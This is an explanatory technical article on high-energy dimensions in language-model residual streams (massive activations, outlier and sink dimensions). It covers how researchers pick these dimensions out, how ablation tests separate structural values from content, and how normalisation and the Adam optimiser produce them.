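# Sink dimensions and content dimensions in a language model's residual stream: what ablation tests can and cannot show

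## What are high-energy dimensions, and what would make one structural or meaningful?

High-energy dimensions are the few coordinates of a language model's internal vectors that hold far larger values than the rest, in some models ten thousand times larger. Researchers have described them in various forms since at least 2021. Some seem to serve a fixed mechanical function regardless of the text, while others may encode information about it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to interpret, steer or compress a model. The most common test for it is a crude one in which researchers overwrite the coordinate, let the computation continue, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

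### From tokens to a prediction

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the workings of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The most familiar examples of large values come from Meta's LLaMA2-7B (2023), which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

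No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes a correction and adds the correction on:

$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + F_i(\text{Norm}(\mathbf{h}_i))$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is one token's vector after $i$ steps, and $F_i$ is the block of computation at that step. This vector is a running total called the residual stream, and each token has its own. A *dimension* is one fixed slot in the vector, so slot 1415 in layer 3 is the same slot as slot 1415 in layer 20. Because blocks only add to the vector, a huge number that an early block writes into a slot stays there until a later block adds its negative.

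The blocks come in two types. An attention block moves information between tokens, and nothing else in the network does. For each token it computes a query vector, compares the query with a key vector from that token and every earlier one, and gets a score $s_j$ for each. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The block then uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors (a third projection of the residual stream). Each block has many heads, which are units that carry out this whole process in parallel. A head's weights add up to 1, so it must distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that much of this attention goes to the first few tokens, even when they carry little meaning. Such tokens are called attention sinks. An MLP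 block (multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward block") processes each token separately. It projects the token's vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width.

Before each block comes a normalisation step, and most of what is odd about large values passes through it. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The Llama and Qwen families use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction:

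$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})_i = g_i \,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $g_i$ is a learned weight for each. All the coordinates go into the denominator. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates that all have magnitude 0.2. RMSNorm (with $g_i = 1$) scales each to magnitude 1. Now change two of them to 2,600 and −1,500. The length jumps from 12.8 to about 3,000, the two big coordinates come out at roughly 55 and −32, and each of the other 4,094 comes out at 0.004. Two numbers have all but erased the rest of the vector, as far as the next block can tell.

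After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's logit. A softmax converts the logits into the next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each token coming next. Ablation tests mostly measure how much this distribution shifts.

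### What the large values look like

The numbers in that example are close to real ones. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and looked at the residual stream in the middle layers, where a short sentence gives about 40,000 values. The median magnitude was 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the fifth was 157. Those four values were in two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or newline. When a text had neither a full stop nor a newline, only two large values appeared, both at the first token.

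In LLaMA2-7B, the large values appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then fall abruptly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models such as Qwen3-8B. One or two early blocks write the spikes, the blocks in between add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those dimensions, and one or a few late blocks write nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The weights also show which dimensions spike. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that dimension 2533 of LLaMA2-7B stands out in the query weights of all 32 layers.

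The size of these effects varies greatly between models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares the length of the first token's vector with that of other tokens, at the layer where the ratio peaks. The ratio is about 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, but only between 1.5 and 2.7 in three OLMo-2 models, and 3.4 and 5.7 in two Qwen 3.5 models. LLaMA2-7B shows the effects clearly, but not every model behaves like it.

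A dimension's *energy* is its average squared value over tokens and inputs, and it splits into two parts, the squared mean and the variance:

$$E[x^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

The squared mean can be read as scaffolding and the variance as information only if one is careful about which tokens go into the average. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so variance makes up 0.3% of the energy at that value's location. If we instead average over every token of a 100-token text in which that dimension is 2,557 at the first token and roughly zero at the other 99, the mean drops to 26 and variance makes up 99% of the energy. This variance comes only from one token differing from the others, which happens in every text, so it carries no information about this particular one.

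### Three phenomena with similar names

The literature on large values conflates at least three things, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

*Massive activations* are the single values just described. Sun and colleagues (2024) loosely defined them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. They occur at a few tokens and in a few dimensions, in the middle of the network.

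An *outlier dimension* is large at most tokens. Its values are usually much less extreme than massive activations, but there are far more of them. The 2024 study also searched LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B for outlier dimensions, using an older criterion (magnitude above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences). It found 10 in one model and 25 in the other, and none of them held massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined four recent models and found persistently large dimensions, which they call residual sinks, in every one. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, unlike in the LLaMA2 models, the two groups overlap, because dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. Other models have only outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next has no value above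 38.5 in its residual stream, yet its dimension 1572 is larger than the others at token after token. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family from August 2025, has a built-in substitute for the attention sink and no massive activations, but it still has residual sinks.

Some outlier dimensions appear only in the last layer, where massive activations have usually disappeared. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran 50,000 text fragments through eight models and picked out the last-layer dimensions whose median value ranked among the most extreme 1%. They found between 4 (OPT-13B) and 38 (Qwen-14B) per model, in layers 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions wide. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, which fits their position. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so any function these dimensions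 have there concerns the choice of output token rather than later attention.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The term *sink dimensions* comes from *See What You Are Told* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text. The paper applies it to dimensions 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and finds the same pair in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model built from the LLaMA2 family by further training on images. Older work uses "rogue dimensions" or "outlier features", and newer work uses "spike channels". In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026), "massive activations" means the highest-magnitude channels of image-generating diffusion transformers, which the paper describes as the main carriers of semantic information. Research on language models uses the same term but usually finds nearly the opposite.

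### Two definitions that make predictions

Calling a dimension "structural" or "content" is useful only if doing so predicts an experimental result. Here $x$ is the value of a dimension at some token and layer, and $\mu$ is its average over many texts at comparable tokens (for example, first tokens are averaged only with other first tokens).

A dimension is *structural* if the model needs $x$ to stay near $\mu$ regardless of the input text. Freezing $x$ at $\mu$ should then have almost no effect, while moving it far from $\mu$ should damage the model's performance.

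A dimension is a *content* dimension if its deviations from $\mu$ change the model's predictions. Freezing it at $\mu$ should then lose information, and the loss should appear on texts and tokens where $x$ was far from $\mu$.

The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B fit the structural definition very closely. When Sun and colleagues (2024) fixed them at their average values, perplexity on WikiText (a standard measure of prediction error, where lower is better) stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero made perplexity infinite. They concluded that these activations work as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of input.

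"Constant" is relative here, since a standard deviation of 141 is small beside a mean of 2,557 but about 700 times the size of an ordinary coordinate. Erasing this variation probably does no harm because of RMSNorm. The spiking dimensions rise and fall together in an almost fixed ratio, as Sun and colleagues observed in 2026, so dividing by the vector's length cancels most of the variation before the next block processes the vector. The definitions depend on whether the network can use a variation, not on how large it is numerically.

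A large coordinate can also be structural because it shrinks all the others, as in the arithmetic above. Qiu and colleagues argue that residual sinks do this, and report that the learned weight $g_i$ for such dimensions can be as low as 0.006, where the average is 1. A dimension with such a low weight passes on almost none of its own value, but it still sets the scale of the other 4,000 or so dimensions.

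A dimension could be both structural and meaningful. For example, its value might stay within 3 of 100 at every token, varying with the topic, while the network depended on the constant 100 and used the variation as information about the topic. Something like this may exist in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues isolated a component of 24 directions in that model, which they identify with the top principal components and outlier dimensions. They call it a "computational scaffold", which sounds structural, but removing it both multiplied next-token loss by 7.5 and cut topic classification accuracy from 98.7% to chance. Because the test removed all 24 directions at once, it does not show whether any single coordinate plays both roles.

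The labels also don't cover every case. OPT-13B has four last-layer dimensions with extreme values, and when Macocco and colleagues set all four to zero, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 42.5%, apparently because the dimensions' contributions to the logits cancel out. This suggests the four are large but neither structural nor content dimensions, though a small effect is weaker evidence than it seems.

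The labels "structural" and "content" apply to a dimension only at certain tokens and layers. Dimension 2533 of LLaMA2-7B holds a fixed, structural value at the first token but an ordinary value at the fortieth, so freezing it at the first token doesn't test what it does at the fortieth. "Content" under this definition also doesn't have to relate to what the text is about. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the dominant dimensions in four models of that period correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. A dimension that tracks position counts as content if later layers use it, because its value varies and freezing it loses information.

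Neither term is settled in the literature. Papers describe roughly the same role as a "bias", "implicit parameter", "rescale factor" or "scaffold". Researchers even disagree about what attention sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts work that treats the sink as a null position, for heads with nothing to attend to, with work that treats it as a staging area where the model stores information for later. A staging area would need to hold some content, while a null position needs only structural dimensions.

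### Why it matters which is which

Much of the everyday toolkit for studying models adds up squares or products over all dimensions, and any such sum goes to whichever coordinates are largest. Cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two vectors are, is one:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Two first-token vectors that share the values 2,600 and −1,500 have a cosine of almost exactly 1 even if all their other coordinates differ, because those 4,094 coordinates contribute less than 0.002% of each vector's squared length. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) gives the same explanation for why outlier tokens are nearly identical across unrelated images.

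In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel measured how severe this problem was in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed at least 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens. They also distinguished two kinds of harm. A dimension with a large constant value pushes all similarities towards 1 but mostly preserves their ranking, while a dimension with large variance changes which pairs look alike. XLNet's last layer had both kinds: after they deleted one dimension, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. The dimensions that dominated the similarity scores did not have a similarly large effect on the models' predictions.

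The problem has persisted in newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) studied nine text-embedding models in which a few directions dominate. Removing the top ten directions raised cosine similarity's mean Spearman correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect. The paper does not treat this as causal proof because the removed directions may also hold signal, which leaves open whether they are structural or carry content.

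Steering vectors carry a similar risk. Researchers make one by averaging the model's activations over prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. They then add the difference to the residual stream to induce the trait. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference-in-means method. A value that is the same in every prompt may fail to cancel in the subtraction if the averages run over all the tokens of a prompt, as they do in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Suppose the prompts in one set are 20 tokens long and those in the other are 25, and every prompt has a single spike of 2,557 in the same dimension, at its first token. The averages in that dimension are 128 and 102, and the difference is 26, over a hundred times the size of an ordinary coordinate.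 The resulting vector would mostly encode prompt length. This example is a calculation, not a reported finding. Leaving the first token out of the average would avoid the problem in models that spike only there.

Dropping the first token does not remove the dominant direction in every model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the residual stream's variance lies along its first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 97%, and it fell to 3% once they dropped the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7% afterwards. The paper is mainly about sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few interpretable directions at a time, which are usually scored by the fraction of variance they explain. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along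 one direction that the autoencoder reproduces almost perfectly, the score understates the error on everything else by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. Their Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the dominant direction "content variance". The name implies that the dominant direction holds no content, but an ablation test would be needed to show this.

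The share of variance can also be much lower than 99.7%. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held 19%. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of models and tokens, and from whether one measures single coordinates or directions that combine several coordinates.

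Researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, to read some property off the activations. The usual penalty on large weights favors high-variance coordinates, which can affect a probe's output through small weights, so a probe may rely on one only because of its scale. But removing the coordinate may remove the information the probe needs. Deng and colleagues kept the dominant component in its own channel alongside the sparse autoencoder, and probes that used only a few of the autoencoder's features then did better.

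High-energy dimensions make compression harder because they widen the range of values that must be stored. Quantization rounds each number to one of a limited set of evenly spaced levels. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and if they must cover −2,600 to 2,600, they are about 20 apart, so a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero. If the large value is structural, engineers can avoid this by storing it once as a constant and using the levels for everything else. If the dimension also carries content, its value changes with the text, so the constant is wrong by a different amount each time.

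## How are candidate dimensions picked out before any intervention?

Nobody can test every combination of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers draw up a short list before they overwrite any values. Nearly every list starts with dimensions whose values are large in magnitude. The rules differ in what they compare a value with to decide whether it is large, and in how many tokens must have a large value in that dimension.

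The oldest rule still in common use comes from work on compression. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) needed to identify the dimensions they could not safely store in 8 bits, which they called outlier features. Sun and colleagues defined massive activations in 2024. In 2025, Macocco and colleagues set a rule for outlier dimensions in the last layer, and *See What You Are Told* set one for sink tokens. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues found their residual sinks by ranking, without a cut-off.

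| What the rule picks | Condition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | magnitude of at least 6.0 in the same dimension, in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions | dimension |
| Massive activation | magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude | single value |
| Last-layer outlier dimension | median over 50,000 texts lies within the top 1% of all absolute values in that layer | dimension |
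| Sink token | largest sink-dimension value, divided by the root mean square of the token's vector, is at least 20 | token |
| Residual sink | highest average absolute value over all tokens, layers and inputs | dimension |

### What the thresholds let through

Dettmers and colleagues chose the 6.0 threshold because compression no longer worsened perplexity once they kept every dimension with a value that large in 16-bit precision. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier feature. In a model with 13 billion parameters, at most seven dimensions met all three thresholds, but those seven held up to 150,000 large values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

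The token condition largely explains why the older rule and Sun and colleagues' rule picked no dimension in common in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. The test sequences were 4,096 tokens long, so the older rule required a dimension to exceed 6 at about 246 tokens, but the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B appear at only two tokens. Conversely, a dimension that has a value of 30 at every token meets the older rule but never reaches the 100 that Sun and colleagues' rule requires.

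The lists would partly overlap on shorter texts. In a 30-token text with one full stop, the two tokens with spikes make up 6.7% of the text. The spikes last from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32, so dimension 2533 would also count as an outlier feature. The lists can overlap even on long texts if a dimension is large everywhere and extreme at the first token, as dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B is. The finding that the lists are disjoint is therefore limited to two LLaMA2 models and one length of text.

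How a rule summarises a dimension over many tokens matters as much as its threshold. For example, in a text of 4,096 tokens, one dimension might be 2,557 at the first token and 0.2 at all the others, while another is 10 throughout. By energy (the mean squared value), the spiking dimension ranks higher, at about 1,600 against 100. By average absolute value, Qiu and colleagues' measure, the steady one ranks higher, at 10 against 0.8. The steady one also ranks higher by the median, at 10 against 0.2, and a spike at a single token could not change that, whatever its size.

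Macocco and colleagues' rule uses a median, and they took only one vector per text, at the end of a 100-word context. Either choice excludes first-token spikes. Their cut-off is also relative, so even a model with no extreme values has a top 1%. Since a dimension needs half of its values in that 1%, at most 2% of dimensions can pass, or 102 in a layer of 5,120. In Pythia-12B, 36 passed. The dimensions that passed were also large in absolute terms, averaging at least eight standard deviations above the mean in every model.

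Even the massive-activation rule, which looks simplest, can give different results depending on which values the median covers. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to 24 newer models, and 20 passed. Three of the four failures were Qwen 3.5 models, whose largest values were modest (122 to 956). The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, failed because its largest value, 7,968, is only about 570 times the median of 13.9. Chen and colleagues took that median over the coordinates of the one token that holds the largest value, while Sun and colleagues took theirs over all the tokens in the layer. For the same model, Chen and colleagues report that the top 10% of values start at 1.37. If that figure covers every token, the overall median is below 1.37, the ratio exceeds 5,800, and the model passes.

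The two groups that studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS disagree more seriously. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations there, but Chen and colleagues report a value of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, over 7,000 times the median at that token. Qiu and colleagues plotted averages over all layers for one set of inputs, while Chen and colleagues took the maximum over about 19.5 million tokens, so a rare spike might show up only in the maximum. It is unclear from either paper whether this explains the disagreement.

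Input format is another hidden choice. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that Sun and colleagues left out the BOS token by default, although most models expect one. They checked that the spikes still appear when it is present, but only in three models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves it out, and feeds Llama-3.2-1B five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the example shown, only the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had massive activations. In that model the spike seems to occur at the first token, whatever the token means.

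### Why neither energy nor variance finds content

All of these rules measure an activation's size, which does not show whether the activation is constant or varies with the text. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The constant part accounts for 99.7% of its energy, so ranking by energy puts a value that hardly depends on the text at the top.

Ranking by variance also puts the same value at the top. Sun and colleagues measured three ordinary positions in the same layer and found standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6. The standard deviation of the "nearly constant" activation is 235 to 470 times as large. Yet the model makes almost no use of this variation, since setting the value to its mean barely changes the predictions.

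Ranking dimensions instead by the share of their energy that is variance would move the massive activation to the bottom, where it seems to belong, but leave the rest in no useful order. The massive activation's share is 0.3% in LLaMA2-7B and 0.01% in LLaMA2-13B. A typical dimension, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, scores 69%, and most of the other 4,000 dimensions are similar.

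Outlier features are harder to classify. The blog post *llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022) lists six sample values of such a dimension: −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67. Their mean is −46.3 and their standard deviation is 15.6, so variance makes up 10% of the energy. The values listed for an ordinary dimension have a standard deviation of about 0.15, a hundredth as large. Based on these values alone, the swing from −20 to −67 between tokens could track something in the text, be variation that later layers don't use, or only change how strongly normalisation shrinks the other dimensions.

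### One dimension, several kinds of token

Part of the trouble is that one average mixes tokens at which a dimension does different things. It helps to sort the tokens into kinds, such as first tokens, delimiters and the rest, and to split the energy in three. If $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance at tokens of kind $t$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean, then

$$E[x^2] = \mu^2 + \text{Var}(\mu_t) + E[\sigma_t^2]$$

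The middle term is the variance between kinds of token, and the last is the variance within a kind.

In the earlier example of a 100-token text, a dimension spikes to about 2,557 at the first token only. Suppose the spike varies by 141 from text to text, and the value at the other 99 tokens varies around zero by 0.5. The squared mean is then 1% of the energy, the difference between the first token and the others accounts for 98.7%, and the variation of the spike accounts for 0.3%. The variation at the other 99 tokens makes up only about four millionths of the total. If the dimension carries anything about the text at ordinary tokens, it is in that tiny share, and no ranking of whole dimensions would find it. The candidate for a test is therefore a dimension at a certain kind of token, rather than a dimension across all tokens.

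Sun and colleagues found spikes only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, so separating out that token is enough in those models. In Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and LLaMA2-70B, they also found spikes at delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". LLaMA2-70B also has spikes at the token "2", but only in certain contexts, such as dates. This makes it harder to separate sink dimensions from content dimensions, because the height of a spike may be fixed while its presence depends on the text.

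The rule in *See What You Are Told* sorts tokens instead of dimensions. It takes the two sink dimensions of LLaMA2-7B from Sun and colleagues as given, and scores each token by how far they dominate its vector. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, a score of 20 means that one sink dimension accounts for about a tenth of the squared length ($20^2/4096 \approx 0.098$), and the highest possible score is 64. The rule doesn't need a list of suspicious words, so it also works for image tokens. However, it can't discover new sink dimensions, and some tokens that meet its criterion receive little attention.

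### Why coordinates stand out at all

All the rules except the one for tokens search for individual coordinates, and it is surprising that this works. Blocks read the residual stream by multiplying it by one weight matrix and write to it through another. If every vector in the stream were rotated and the opposite rotation built into the weights, the model would compute the same thing with entirely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argued in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that large quantities should therefore spread out across coordinates. A vector of length 3,000 that points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical coordinate of only $3000/\sqrt{4096} \approx 47$. When trained models put nearly all of a vector's length in one or two coordinates, something has made those coordinates special, and the model has what Elhage and colleagues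 call a privileged basis.

They measured this with kurtosis, taken over the coordinates of one token's vector:

$$\kappa = \frac{E_d[(x_d - \bar{x})^4]}{\left(E_d[(x_d - \bar{x})^2]\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average coordinate. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates follow a bell curve and $\kappa$ is 3. The more a few of them dominate, the higher it gets. In a model with 200 million parameters, $\kappa$ was far above 3, and after a random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3.

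Elhage and colleagues then went looking for the cause. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that does not. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. Another suspect was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favor keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the trained model at random, its loss hardly moved. (A forum post, *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, cites the paper as showing that one cannot rotate the stream and the weights together. The experiment found the opposite.)

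That left Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. An optimiser turns the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, into an update of the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. If two weights have gradients 3 and 4, Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, because it divides each gradient by its own size. If the axes are rotated so that the whole gradient, of length 5, lies along one of them, Adam moves only along that axis, which is a different direction from before. Gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

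Elhage and colleagues stopped short of concluding that Adam was the cause, because they had not trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, made that comparison with a 12-million-parameter model of children's stories. Excess kurtosis ($\kappa - 3$) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam and about 3 under gradient descent. Their gradient-descent model also predicted text worse, so it may simply have learned less. That objection does not apply to their second experiment, in which a version of Adam they built to rotate the gradients before averaging them removed the outliers without hurting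 performance.

The same dependence on axes appears inside attention heads. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two stay identical under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key weights differed by 56%. This result supports the explanation but doesn't test it on the residual stream.

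Adam explains why some coordinates are special, but not which ones. The forum post *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers* traces one of them to chance. In a small model with 768 dimensions, the random starting vector for the word "the" had a value of −3.7 in dimension 275. Because "the" is so common, this shifted the dimension's average. The output weights for words that often follow "the" shifted the same way, the MLP blocks began to push in that direction too, and within two training steps nearly every token was moving in the negative direction.

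The same outlier channels are large for every text. Kaul and colleagues therefore suspect that these channels are an artefact of the optimiser and match no meaningful feature of the input, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The optimiser can explain why a quantity lies along a coordinate instead of at an angle to it, but the quantity itself may be a constant or a signal. According to the same forum post, dimension 275 varies with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

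### Directions and principal components

Individual coordinates are only approximately special, and a meaningful quantity may be spread over several of them. For example, dimension 275 holds about half of the uncertainty signal, and dimensions 360 and 573 hold about a quarter each, so ablating dimension 275 alone would leave about half the signal in place. The BOS token is a further complication because it has a slightly positive value in dimension 275 and its largest value in dimension 360.

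A search over coordinates can find nothing if the large values lie along directions that don't line up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained one model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3 and no outlier dimensions. After rotation into the coordinates in which the blocks compute, the same vectors had tails about as heavy as an ordinary model's.

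Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this problem because its components rotate with the stream. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A single component can combine several coordinates. The two massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, at 2,557 and −1,507, rise and fall together, so PCA merges them into one direction with weights of about 0.86 and −0.51. PCA also subtracts the average vector first, so it leaves out a dimension that equals 100 at every token, even if the model would fail without it. It still includes a spike at the first token, because that token differs from the others.

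The principal components also depend heavily on which tokens are included, as Delisle and Tan showed when they dropped the first token in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike a dimension's number, which is the same for any text, a principal component has to be recomputed for each set of texts, so two groups that study "the first component" of the same model may be overwriting different directions.

A change of optimiser that removes dominant coordinates would probably leave dominant directions in place. Singh shows that Muon, a newer optimiser, does not depend on the coordinate axes in the way Adam does. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares the two on GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates. The effective rank of the model's representations, roughly the number of directions that matter, was 28.3 with Adam and 29.7 with Muon.

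## What do sink dimensions do inside the network?

Researchers can trace what sink dimensions do from block to block, which they can't yet do for most other large coordinates. An early block writes the spike into the first token's vector, and a late block cancels it. Between those two blocks, normalisation turns the vector into a nearly constant input for every attention block, and heads direct surplus attention to it. Much of the detail comes from Sun and colleagues in 2026 (a different group from the one that named massive activations in 2024), who traced the values through Llama and Qwen models and then trained their own models to see which design choices cause them.

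### How the value gets there

The first token has nothing before it. Attention only looks backwards, so every head at that position gives its full weight to the token itself, and the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \mathbf{W}_{VO}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the normalised vector and $\mathbf{W}_{VO}$ combines the value and output weights of all the heads. The matrix is the same for every text, so training can shape it to push whatever token comes first towards one direction, the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, and 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens spiked there. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tried. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

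Full stops and newlines reach the same state in a similar way. In the early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, whatever came before it, so roughly the same fixed matrix acts on them.

An MLP block then turns alignment with the trigger direction into a huge number. The MLP in Llama-style models computes two projections of its input, passes one through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two together. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and for spiking tokens it does very little. The block is then multiplying two linear functions of the same input, which makes each output coordinate a quadratic function of that input. In a spiking dimension $k$, a single direction dominates:

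$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the trigger direction with length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between it and the input, and $\lambda_k$ is a constant that depends on the weights and is very large for only a few dimensions. Squaring separates tokens sharply. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $\mathbf{s}$. A token with a cosine of 1/2 has 32 times that projection and gets 1,024 times the output. The spiking dimensions share nearly the same trigger direction and differ mainly in $\lambda_k$, which is why they rise together in a fixed ratio.

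Squaring makes it efficient to write a large value, but networks can also produce large values without it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in which the largest value reached 688 with a single linear layer in place of each MLP and 637 with extra attention blocks instead of MLPs, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. The models without standard MLPs built up the value over several layers.

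Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, searched ten models for the layer where the value first appears. They found it at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, which agrees with the blocks Sun and colleagues identified. However, Sun and colleagues also list a second block in Qwen2.5-7B, one layer later, so "single" slightly oversimplifies.

Shi and colleagues also found that the normalisation before the MLP is partly responsible for the amplification. Plain RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, but the learned weights can make some vectors longer than others. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated on dimensions with large weights, so it comes out longer than the others. When they removed this normalisation, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP instead, large values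 still arose in the middle layers and then faded.

### What normalisation does to the rest of the vector

RMSNorm lets a few large coordinates all but erase the rest of a vector, and removing them reverses the effect. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates in which one is 2,500 and each of the others is 0.5 or −0.5. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2500^2 + 4095 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 39.07$$

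If we set the large coordinate to zero first, the root mean square is only about 0.50. Leaving out the learned weights $g_i$, the results are:

| | Large coordinate | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| In the residual stream | 2,500 | ±0.5 |
| After RMSNorm | 64.0 | ±0.013 |
| After RMSNorm, with the large coordinate set to zero | 0 | ±1.0 |

Without the large value, the other 4,095 coordinates are about 78 times larger after normalization. Zeroing a sink dimension therefore changes every coordinate that the next block receives at that token.

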